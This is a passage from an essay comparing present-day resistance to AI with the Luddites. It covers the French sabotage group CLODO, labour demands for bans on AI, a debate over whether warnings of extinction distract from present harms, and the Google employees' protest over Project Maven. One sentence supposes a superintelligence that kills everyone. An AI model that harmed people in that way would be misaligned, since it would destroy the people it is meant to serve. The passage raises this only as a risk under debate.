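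The French group CLODO blurred the distinction between these calls and labour Luddism. Its initials stood for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers, and also spelled a slang word for a homeless person. Between 1980 and 1983 it attacked computer companies and government offices, mostly around Toulouse. In January 1983 it set off three explosive charges at a computer centre of the regional prefecture, causing 30 million francs in damage. Its attacks seriously injured nobody, and the police never identified a member.

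CLODO destroyed computers, as Herbert's rebels did, but its reasons did not depend on computers being able to think. In a 1980 statement, members said that they worked in data processing and that rulers used the computer "to exploit, to put on file, to control, and to repress". They complained about surveillance, profit and the treatment of workers, and later set fire to the offices of an American manufacturer over the invasion of Grenada.

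CLODO did not expect society to give up computers either, but it called computer tools "perverted at their very origin", which is close to Ali's suggestion that AI is inherently colonial. On the five questions, CLODO shared the Luddites' view of who was to blame and the jihad's choice of what to destroy, but never made clear what would have satisfied it.

Even Merchant's position is shifting. In *On Refusing AI*, Merchant sees a new kind of protest, in which people have moved on from asking whether a given product is good or bad to asking, "do we want AI to exist in this space at all?" A school or publisher that answers no has adopted a local ban. Nichols (2026) likewise invokes Luddism in the title of *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It’s Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, which opens with Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres.

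Labour disputes have turned into demands for a ban before, in Yorkshire. Workers can bargain over pay for their remaining tasks when a machine threatens only one of them, but if it threatens the whole trade, they may have nothing left to bargain with, and keeping the machine out becomes the only demand that would save them. If AI keeps getting better at office work, I expect more labour disputes to turn into demands for a ban, even among people who have never worried about machine minds.

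### Whether talk of thinking machines is a distraction

In AI Now Institute's *How AI Adoption Is Sitting With Workers*, Merchant warns against relying mainly on what chief executives say about AI at work. He sees a "wide gulf" between their predictions and what happens in workplaces. Labour critics often extend this complaint to talk of superintelligence. They argue that calling a product almost godlike makes it sound worth buying, that managers can blame AI for their own decisions to eliminate departments, and that legislators spend time on hypothetical minds that they could spend on wages and surveillance.

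Managers decide whether to let software dismiss workers, and calling that decision technological progress makes it harder to challenge. But a warning can be true even when it benefits a company. The world does depend on oil, for example, even though oil companies would benefit from people saying so.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured opinions, so they can't settle what happens in a legislature with limited time. Still, Sanders addressed both concerns in his two bills.

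People who fear extinction can fairly answer that a better contract doesn't reduce the risk. The video game performers' agreement governs copies of performers but doesn't limit how powerful a system anyone may train, and it wouldn't protect union members from a superintelligence that killed everyone. Hoel could add that a union contract protects the people who sign it, and a machine mind would not be one of them. Workers who owned the laboratories might also be as eager as any other shareholders to build superintelligence first.

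Organised workers could do more about these dangers than that reply implies, because companies need workers to build AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some resigned. They weren't asking for money. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.
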